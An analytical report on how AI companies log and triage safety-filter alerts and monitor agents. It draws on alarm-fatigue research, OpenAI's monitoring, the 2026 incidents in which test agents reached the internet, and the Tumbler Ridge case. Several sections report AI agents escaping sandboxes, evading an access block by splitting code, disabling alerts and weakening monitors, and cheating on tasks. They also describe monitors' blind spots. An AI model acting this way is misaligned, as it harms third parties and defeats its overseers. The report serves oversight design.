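Reviewers can use targeted sampling to look for missed messages where they are more likely to be. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes an analyst who searched for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content. The analyst used the refusals to find answers that the safety layers had let through, which is a good reason to log refusals even if nobody reads most of them.

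The gain can be large. In the running example, the million or so people with an activation on a given day also send about 9 million unflagged messages. If half of the 50 missed messages came from those people, one in 360,000 of their unflagged messages would be dangerous, about 55 times the rate in unflagged traffic as a whole. Dangerous messages would still be too rare for people to find by reading, so a second automated filter would have to narrow the sample first.

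This method overlooks people who never trigger a safety layer. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped related prompts into sets and found that 83.1% of the first jailbreak prompts came at the beginning of a set, before any refusal. Kireyev's finding that 20% of follow-up messages escalate is compatible with this, since it describes what people do after a refusal and leaves out those who began with a jailbreak. If a user's first jailbreak works, there may be no refusal nearby for an analyst to search from. Some random sampling of accounts without activations is therefore worth keeping, despite its low yield.

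### Are routine refusals worthless?

Routine refusals are much more worth keeping when they are collected with times, versions and account identifiers, because reviewers can use these details to notice a broken filter or choose which unflagged messages to sample. An engineer who has read a few hundred mistaken activations might reasonably doubt that routine refusals are worth keeping at all, and a single refusal with no stored text or account identifier hardly is.

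No published study appears to have tested the stronger claim that a history of refusals helps predict which accounts will later cause harm. Kireyev's work comes closest, but it mainly follows users to their next message and doesn't establish whether their requests were dangerous. Deshmukh and colleagues follow people for longer, but only through story prompts, where refusals often concern sexual content.

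Such a study would have to compare accounts with and without refusals over several months, matched by subject and level of use. Reviewers would judge samples of later activity without knowing which accounts had been refused before. They would also need evidence from outside the safety layers, such as confirmed fraud reports. If the study counted only what the filter flagged as misuse, people who often trigger the filter would seem to confirm the prediction by triggering it again.

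Even if a study clearly showed that a history of refusals predicts harm, the base-rate problem would remain. Suppose one account in 100,000 goes on to cause serious harm, and a history of refusals makes this ten times more likely. Of every 10,000 accounts with such a history, 9,999 would still be harmless. The tenfold increase might justify sampling those accounts more often, but it would be a poor reason to suspend them or report their owners. AI companies have the account histories needed to measure the actual rate.

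## What happens to reviewers who get too many alerts?

The example filter produces 1,000,949 activations a day. If the company sent every one to a person and each reviewer judged 200 a day, it would need about 5,000 reviewers working each day, or a staff of about 7,000 if each worked five days a week. The figure of 200 is an assumption that allows 2.4 minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. Review times could range from a few seconds for a single flagged sentence to half an hour for a long session with an agent.

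Hiring 5,000 reviewers would keep the queue from growing, but they could still stop trusting alerts that are nearly always false, or miss a rare dangerous message even while looking for it. Hospitals, chemical plants, security teams and airports have all faced versions of these problems.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose the company hires only 500 reviewers. They judge 100,000 alerts a day and leave about 900,000 unread. After 30 days the backlog is 27 million alerts, or 270 days' work. If the reviewers start with the oldest alerts, they will reach a message sent on day 30 about nine months later. If they start with the newest, they will see some messages promptly but never open nine-tenths of the alerts, including about 855 of the 950 dangerous messages that the filter catches each day.

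Computer security teams work with volumes approaching this. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million network alerts that one security centre logged between 2018 and 2022. The centre protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. It logged about 79,000 alerts a day, enough to occupy almost 400 people if each reviewed 200. In slides on the same study, Yang (2024) lists 227 reports of true attacks over the 20 years to 2022, an average of about 11 a year. The two counts cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate precision, but true attacks were evidently a tiny share of what the centre logged.

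### Milford Haven and the limits on plant alarms

A team with enough people for an average day can still be overwhelmed when alerts surge. Before the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, staff faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours", according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

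The case summary in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. The operators therefore had to work out that one of their instruments was wrong, which is hard to do from a long list of separate alarms. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also lists inadequate maintenance and a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, so the alarms were only one of several causes.

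Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. After one incident, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

Two industry guides set limits on such loads. EEMUA 191 comes from a Britain-based association of companies that use engineering equipment, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, which is no longer the current one.

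| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes while the plant is stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds what the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is one alarm every ten minutes because the IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to take about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover. At that rate, a 12-hour shift would have 72 alarms, and the Esso operators received almost 120 times as many.

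A reviewer who judges 200 AI alerts a day gets about four every ten minutes, twice the rate that counts as poor in a control room. If each reviewer got one every ten minutes, the company would need about 21,000 reviewers at work instead of 5,000. But a person who only has to judge a short message can work faster than one who has to bring a chemical process back under control, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust its benchmarks. An AI company would do better to copy the method behind the benchmarks, by timing how long a careful judgement takes and setting the daily load from that.

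Some engineers think the industry pays too much attention to the number of alarms. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, argues that effective alarms depend on making the right choices, not on reaching a specific number. HSE similarly wants every alarm to be useful to the operator and to have a defined response. Many AI safety-filter activations would not meet that standard. If a reviewer can only close the alert for a correctly refused request, the event should be logged but not sent for review, which would waste the reviewer's time.

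### When most alerts are false

People who receive many uninformative alerts tend to respond to fewer of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from software that warns doctors about problems with a prescription, such as a bad interaction between two drugs. Doctors usually override these warnings and prescribe anyway. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

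Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians fail to respond to alerts. The first is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert as they grow used to it. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a test, and about 330,000 drug alerts.

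Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect.

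These comparisons between clinicians are observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may differ in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had. The result also applies only to reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation when they followed six new reminders over time. However, an earlier study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. It is therefore unsettled whether fatigue builds up over months, but the finding about repeats suggests an easy improvement for AI companies. One blocked question can produce several activations when a program retries it or passes it to fallback models, and the company could merge these into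 a single alert.

Alerts from bedside and wearable monitors have had similar effects. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and some switched them off. A few of the studies linked frequent false alarms to worse clinical decisions.

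Asking staff whether they feel tired of alerts can be misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one interviewee said the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on them. By contrast, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses with fewer than ten. But that study compared different nurses at one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

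Security analysts are probably a closer match for AI reviewers, since judging alerts is their job rather than an interruption to it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of analysts' views of the alarms their tools produce, so the 99% shouldn't be taken as a measured rate for the industry. Alahmadi and colleagues expect that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions. According to a figure Yang cites, 70% of respondents said that managing threat alerts affected them emotionally. People who review chatbot conversations would also have to read about abuse and suicide.

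### When ignoring an alert is correct

A high override rate often means that the alerts were wrong, not that people have stopped paying attention. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. When pharmacists, doctors or nurses checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

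A study by Nanji and colleagues, included in the review, shows that override rates are a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. The checkers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have treated the two alerts alike, even though it needed to issue fewer allergy alerts and get doctors to take the kidney alerts more seriously.

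Inappropriate overrides seem to hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs after such overrides, and Poly and colleagues report that it increased in all five.

The link between the number of alerts and the override rate is also weaker than we would expect if fatigue explained the overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship between the two across studies, and a study in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. Both results make sense if clinicians respond mainly to how useful the alerts are. In that case, a company that cut its alerts at random would reduce its reviewers' workload but do little to increase their trust in the alerts.

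For the example filter, the override rate is almost useless for measuring reviewers' attention. Because 99.9% of alerts are false, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 99.9% of them. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time. To tell the two apart, the company would have to look only at how they handled the dangerous messages.

### When people miss what they are looking for

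Even reviewers who trust the alerts and have time to read them may miss dangerous messages because these are so rare. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

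One explanation for why people miss rare targets, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that they get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses in attention. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. This difference matters for reviewers because forcing them to slow down might reduce hasty answers but could make their minds wander more.

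Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although hard-to-read scans and well-hidden objects presumably cause some of those misses.

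Dangerous messages are about as rare in the example queue as cancers are in a screening programme. They make up about 0.095% of the filter's activations, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 0.115%. If reviewers missed 30% of the 950 dangerous messages in the queue, they would miss 285, almost six times as many as the 50 the filter misses.

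Reviewers would also make mistakes on harmless messages. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of them, they would produce about 10,000 false confirmations and 665 correct ones a day. A company that reported every confirmed case would report about 15 harmless cases for each dangerous one, even though a person had read them all.

The 30% miss rate was measured on pictures and may differ for text. Some dangerous messages are obvious, and reviewers might miss far fewer of those. But a conversation that becomes dangerous only on its fortieth turn may be as hard to spot as a faint shadow on a scan.

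Researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It gave searchers bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. Judging by the title of the 2025 study, greater motivation may also help.

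A company that can afford it could reduce these misses by having two reviewers read each message. If each reviewer missed 30% of dangerous messages and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 9%, or about 86 of the 950. The company would need 10,000 reviewers a day instead of 5,000. In practice, both reviewers would probably struggle with the same subtle messages, so the gain would be smaller.

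The company could instead add test messages to the queue to make dangerous ones less rare. Adding about 9,200 a day would raise the share of dangerous messages to 1%, the level at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets. Reaching 10% would take about 110,000 test messages a day and 550 more reviewers, and untrained searchers can still miss 40% of targets at that level. In breast screening, inserted test cases did no better than double reading. A few test messages are still worth adding to measure how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers missed 30 of 100, the company could estimate their miss rate on messages of that kind at 30%, give or take about nine percentage points.

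### Records that nobody has to answer

Stored records don't cause these problems unless someone has to respond to them. At one kilobyte per record, a million activations in a day would take up about one gigabyte, and storing another million would not make any reviewer slower or less attentive. The experiments on fatigue and rare targets are therefore a reason for a company to limit alerts, but not to delete its logs.

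A log can also show whether alerts are worth reviewing. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored the heart traces, other readings, settings and alarms of 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists then labelled 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms under a fixed protocol, with 95% agreement between raters. They could do this because they had the original signals as well as the alarms. An AI company would likewise need the stored text to find out which alerts its reviewers wrongly dismissed.

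## How do AI companies choose which activations people see?

A company can log every activation but send only a few to its reviewers. Published triage systems mostly work in stages. A filter that needs little compute checks all traffic, and a stronger model that needs more examines whatever the filter flags. The company can then merge related cases, score them by severity and send the most severe ones to reviewers. It also needs to check a random sample of the discarded cases, because otherwise it might never learn which dangerous ones the system dropped.

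### Two stages in the running example

Suppose a second model reads each message that the example filter flags, along with the rest of the conversation, and keeps 90% of the dangerous messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 950 | 999,999 | 0.095% |
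| Kept by the second model | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

If each reviewer can judge 200 alerts a day, ten reviewers could judge all 1,855, whereas the filter alone would have produced enough alerts to need 5,000 reviewers. The ten reviewers would probably also be more accurate, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

The second model also discards 95 dangerous messages. Together with the 50 that the filter missed, 145 of the 1,000 never reach a person, so recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. Later stages can't recover the 50 missed by the filter, since they receive only what it passes on.

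A company could make the first stage more sensitive. If the filter caught 99% of dangerous messages and flagged 1% of harmless ones, the second model would keep 891 dangerous messages instead of 855. But it would have to process ten times as many messages, and reviewers would get about 10,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. A third stage could remove most of those, but it would use more computing and probably miss more dangerous messages.

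### When both stages make the same mistakes

A precision of 46% is probably too optimistic. It depends on the second model wrongly keeping only 0.1% of the harmless messages that the filter flagged by mistake. Unlike typical harmless messages, many of these come from people who work on sensitive subjects, so the second model may misjudge them too.

Suppose 5% of the false activations, or about 50,000 messages, are hard cases of this kind, and the second model wrongly keeps a fifth of them but still only 0.1% of the other 950,000. Reviewers would then receive about 10,950 false alerts and 855 correct ones. Precision would be about 7%, and the company would need 59 reviewers a day instead of ten. The company should test the second model on messages that the first stage has flagged, because a test on a random selection of harmless traffic might lead it to expect the 46% precision.

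The effect on dangerous messages is less clear. The filter probably catches the more obvious ones, so the second model may keep more than 90% of those. However, a request disguised as coursework could get past both stages, and adding the second would not help catch it.

A later stage is more useful if it has information the earlier one lacked. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sessions, which lets a reviewer see how separate actions fit together.

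### Grouping and ranking the alerts

Merging alerts from the same account saves reading time and gives the reviewer context. Forty flagged messages from one person can become a single case, with the messages in order. A severity score determines which cases wait, but doesn't reduce their number. If 1,855 alerts arrive and staff can review only 1,000, the other 855 should be the least serious. But a serious case with a low score may go unread, even though the filter flagged it.

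Grouping by topic can reveal a pattern across many accounts, but the company has to process many people's conversations to find it. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses language models to find such patterns without showing analysts the raw chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes the main steps. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions and removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Another model then grades each group's summary for privacy, from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details). The original version also arranges the groups in a hierarchy for easier browsing.

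An analyst could use a system like this to notice that 3,000 people had pasted the same jailbreak, without opening any of their conversations. It is much less useful for finding one dangerous person. Someone who plans an attack over eight chats probably won't form a group of 50, so the privacy rule would remove them from the results. The summaries also leave out identifiers, so a reviewer who found a coordinated campaign would need another record to know which accounts to investigate.

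*Clio* (2024) warns that identifying details could get through several privacy protections if those protections fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* examines the same weakness from an attacker's perspective. A company that uses these summaries for triage should therefore restrict access to them, even though they contain far less information than the original chats.

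### Sampling the discarded cases

People can realistically check what the second model discards. In the example, it discards about 999,000 messages a day, of which 95, or roughly one in 10,500, are dangerous. A team that read 500 of them at random each day would expect to find a dangerous one about every three weeks. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but far more than the team would find by reading messages the filter never flagged, because only one in 20 million of those is dangerous.

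The first stage of a system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 uses probes that read a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sets these probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same system, reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

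In the running example, a random 5% sample would send the second model about 50 million messages a day, including two or three of the 50 dangerous ones that the filter missed. If the second model wrongly kept 0.1% of the harmless messages, the sample would add about 50,000 false alerts a day, some 27 times as many alerts as the rest of the system produces. OpenAI's system has further automated stages that can remove such mistakes before anyone gets an alert. A company with only two stages would have to take a smaller sample or use a much stricter threshold for the sampled messages.

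### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

The most informative public figures on triage come from OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, Tarre reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. The monitor examined each session within 30 minutes after it ended and assigned it a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

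If "tens of millions" of sessions means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one session in 20,000. The alerts averaged about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the number of unprompted cases was lower.

Some alerts led to practical changes. In one case, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting up a suspicious piece of code so that no single step would stand out, before switching to an approach that complied with the restriction. OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them. An engineer would probably have learned much less from a count of errors than from reading the whole session.

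OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,000 alerts reviewers confirmed, so readers can't calculate the monitor's precision from the published figures. The figures also leave out the number of lower-severity flags. Fewer than 0.1% of sessions were outside the system, mainly in custom or local set-ups, but that could still mean up to 20,000 unmonitored sessions for every 20 million.

The biggest unknown is how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees reported separately, but doesn't say how many they reported. If they reported only ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. If they reported 30, the chance would be about one in 5,600. Employees also tend to report what they can see, such as a deleted file, and those cases might be easier for a monitor to catch than subtle ones. OpenAI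 acknowledges that it can't yet measure the miss rate confidently on open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

The red-teaming could help fill this gap, because staff know which sessions they staged. OpenAI could publish the share of staged attempts that the monitor caught, broken down by how hard staff tried to hide them.

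### When people saw the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows what the company recorded, when it received alerts and how staff responded.

| Date in 2026 | Record, sighting or alert | Response |
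|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Earliest known file that an agent left in a shared software service | No alert reported |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | No effective escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts staff to unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to a test and decide that it can continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after the shared service fails | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it, and tests resume on 7 July |
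| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No alert reported |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool reports unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

People had therefore seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the intrusion, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the late-May sighting and the June alert as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff had too many alerts to read. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important it was. The company needed a rule for when an alert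 should stop a test and a reliable way to connect observations from different teams.

Agents then had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when someone first opened that alert.

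OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors that read models' written reasoning covered most internal coding and many training runs, but not these tests. The March figures therefore didn't apply where the problem arose. OpenAI did keep enough of the agents' reasoning and actions to reconstruct their behaviour afterwards.

Anthropic had records but received no alert when its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found all three by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach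 had not noticed anything.

The search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally checked such tests only by running an automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards, but it doesn't give the sample size. A random 5% sample would have had a 74% chance of missing all six runs, and even if it had included one, the review would still have had to recognise the problem. For at least twelve weeks nobody knew what to look for in the stored transcripts, though they were very useful once someone did.

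### What the companies changed

Since the incidents, both companies have tried to shorten the time between a flag and a response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, sets a target of alerting someone within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had applied in June and the system had given that month's alert the highest priority, the staff who received it would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

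When Anthropic's new classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action and ends the task before notifying a person. This makes slow review less dangerous, but each false positive interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI also plans to develop automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

The OpenAI system described in October has four stages. After the probes, a model reviews an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person, as Diario TI reports. Frontier training runs and internal use of Codex skip the probes and start with the reviewing model,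 according to NDTV Profit.

OpenAI also separates the work of security investigators, who look for events that need intervention, from that of alignment investigators, who look for behaviour worth studying. An odd but harmless session can therefore go to researchers without alerting the person on call. Whether OpenAI should tell outsiders about such behaviour is a separate decision, as is whether to refer a user to the police.

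To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and has published no independent validation. The result may also overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at finding this type of behaviour in its retrospective reviews.

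A real case in September provides better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model reached the internet during training and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. One success can't establish how often the system misses an escape.

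### AI models as reviewers

Without AI reviewers, companies couldn't monitor this much activity. Reading 20 million agent sessions in five months, at half an hour each, would take more than 8,000 people working every day. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches, though this varies considerably by workload. That is expensive for a company running very large models, but far more practical than hiring thousands of people, who could also get bored when nearly every case is harmless.

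However, a model may share blind spots with the system it monitors, especially if both come from the same company. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts of Claude research agents for cheating and found attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. A reviewer that relies on this reasoning could miss an agent that cheats without writing down its plan, so the true rate could be higher.

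Anthropic's July incidents illustrate how a reviewing model could repeat an agent's mistake. The instructions told the models that the test was a simulation without internet access, and some of them explained away evidence that they had reached real systems. A reviewing model that read the same instructions and reasoning might accept the same explanation, but network records would have shown that the connection was real. The final stage of OpenAI's system is valuable because it uses evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. A reviewing model from another company might also help, although it could have learned similar habits from similar training data.

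An agent may also be able to interfere with its monitor. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents interfered with an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more generally. A company should keep the monitor's settings and logs where the agents can't change them, and have a separate system raise an alarm if the usual flow of alerts stops.

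People have to check the AI reviewers' work, but people make mistakes too. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. Problems began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If a company tracks its planted test messages through every stage, it can count how many the filter, the second model and the human reviewers each pass on, and see where the rest are lost.

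## When should a company report a flagged user to the police?

Once triage gets the right alert to a reviewer with time to read it, the company must still decide whether to tell anyone outside. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, and closed the account without contacting the police. About eight months later, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

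### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the posts and passed them to staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

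OpenAI's own account is broadly consistent with this. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

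The attack took place on 10 February 2026. Five of the dead were students, at least 25 other people were wounded, and the shooter killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police once it learned of the attack. After the shooter's name became public, it discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to the first account.

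In June 2025 the flag worked, people read it, and a dozen of them took the time to argue about it, so reviewer overload doesn't explain the decision. If OpenAI made a mistake at that point, it was in the reporting threshold or in how managers applied it. OpenAI also failed to detect the second account, which a lower reporting threshold would not have fixed. There may also have been a problem with the model itself. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that an American journalist obtained some of the conversations and learned that ChatGPT had taught the shooter to get around its safeguards.

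Outsiders can't yet judge whether the June conversations met the threshold. The Government of British Columbia refers to "explicit, flagged threats", which appears to conflict with OpenAI's description. The province asked for the chat history, but OpenAI refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for a separate investigation into the company's use of personal information. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (CityNews, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

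### The old test and the looser one

In 2025, OpenAI's threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter implies that reviewers looked for a target, a means and a time in the conversation. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone who is planning violence may not mention all three to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

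OpenAI described its process in a policy post on 28 April 2026. After an automated flag, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate it. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

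The wording of the threshold has therefore barely changed, but different evidence can now satisfy it. Neither the letter nor the April post defines "imminent", although whether the Tumbler Ridge account met the threshold depends on what that word means. If it means within days or weeks, even a reviewer who had foreseen the February attack would have had to conclude in June that it was not imminent. OpenAI says it would refer the account today, so it must now read the word more broadly or infer imminence from weaker signs.

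The letter says only that the new criteria were introduced "several months" before it was written. If they were in place before the attack, reviewing accounts already banned for violence again might have led to a referral in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. It would be sensible to do one whenever a company lowers its threshold for reporting users, at least where data-protection rules let it keep the conversations.

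Two other cases show how hard it is to decide when to report a user. Mint, also relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 and reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. In one, OpenAI had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. In another, OpenAI's leaders decided not to report a teenager in Texas who had role-played an attack on his school for hours and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun.

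In the Texas conversations, the teenager named a target and a means but presented it all as fantasy. Employees know of no violence by the teenager since then, which is some evidence for the leaders' decision, but they might not have heard about it. ChatGPT reportedly continued the fantasy instead of refusing, so a log of refusals could have failed to record any of the sessions.

### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

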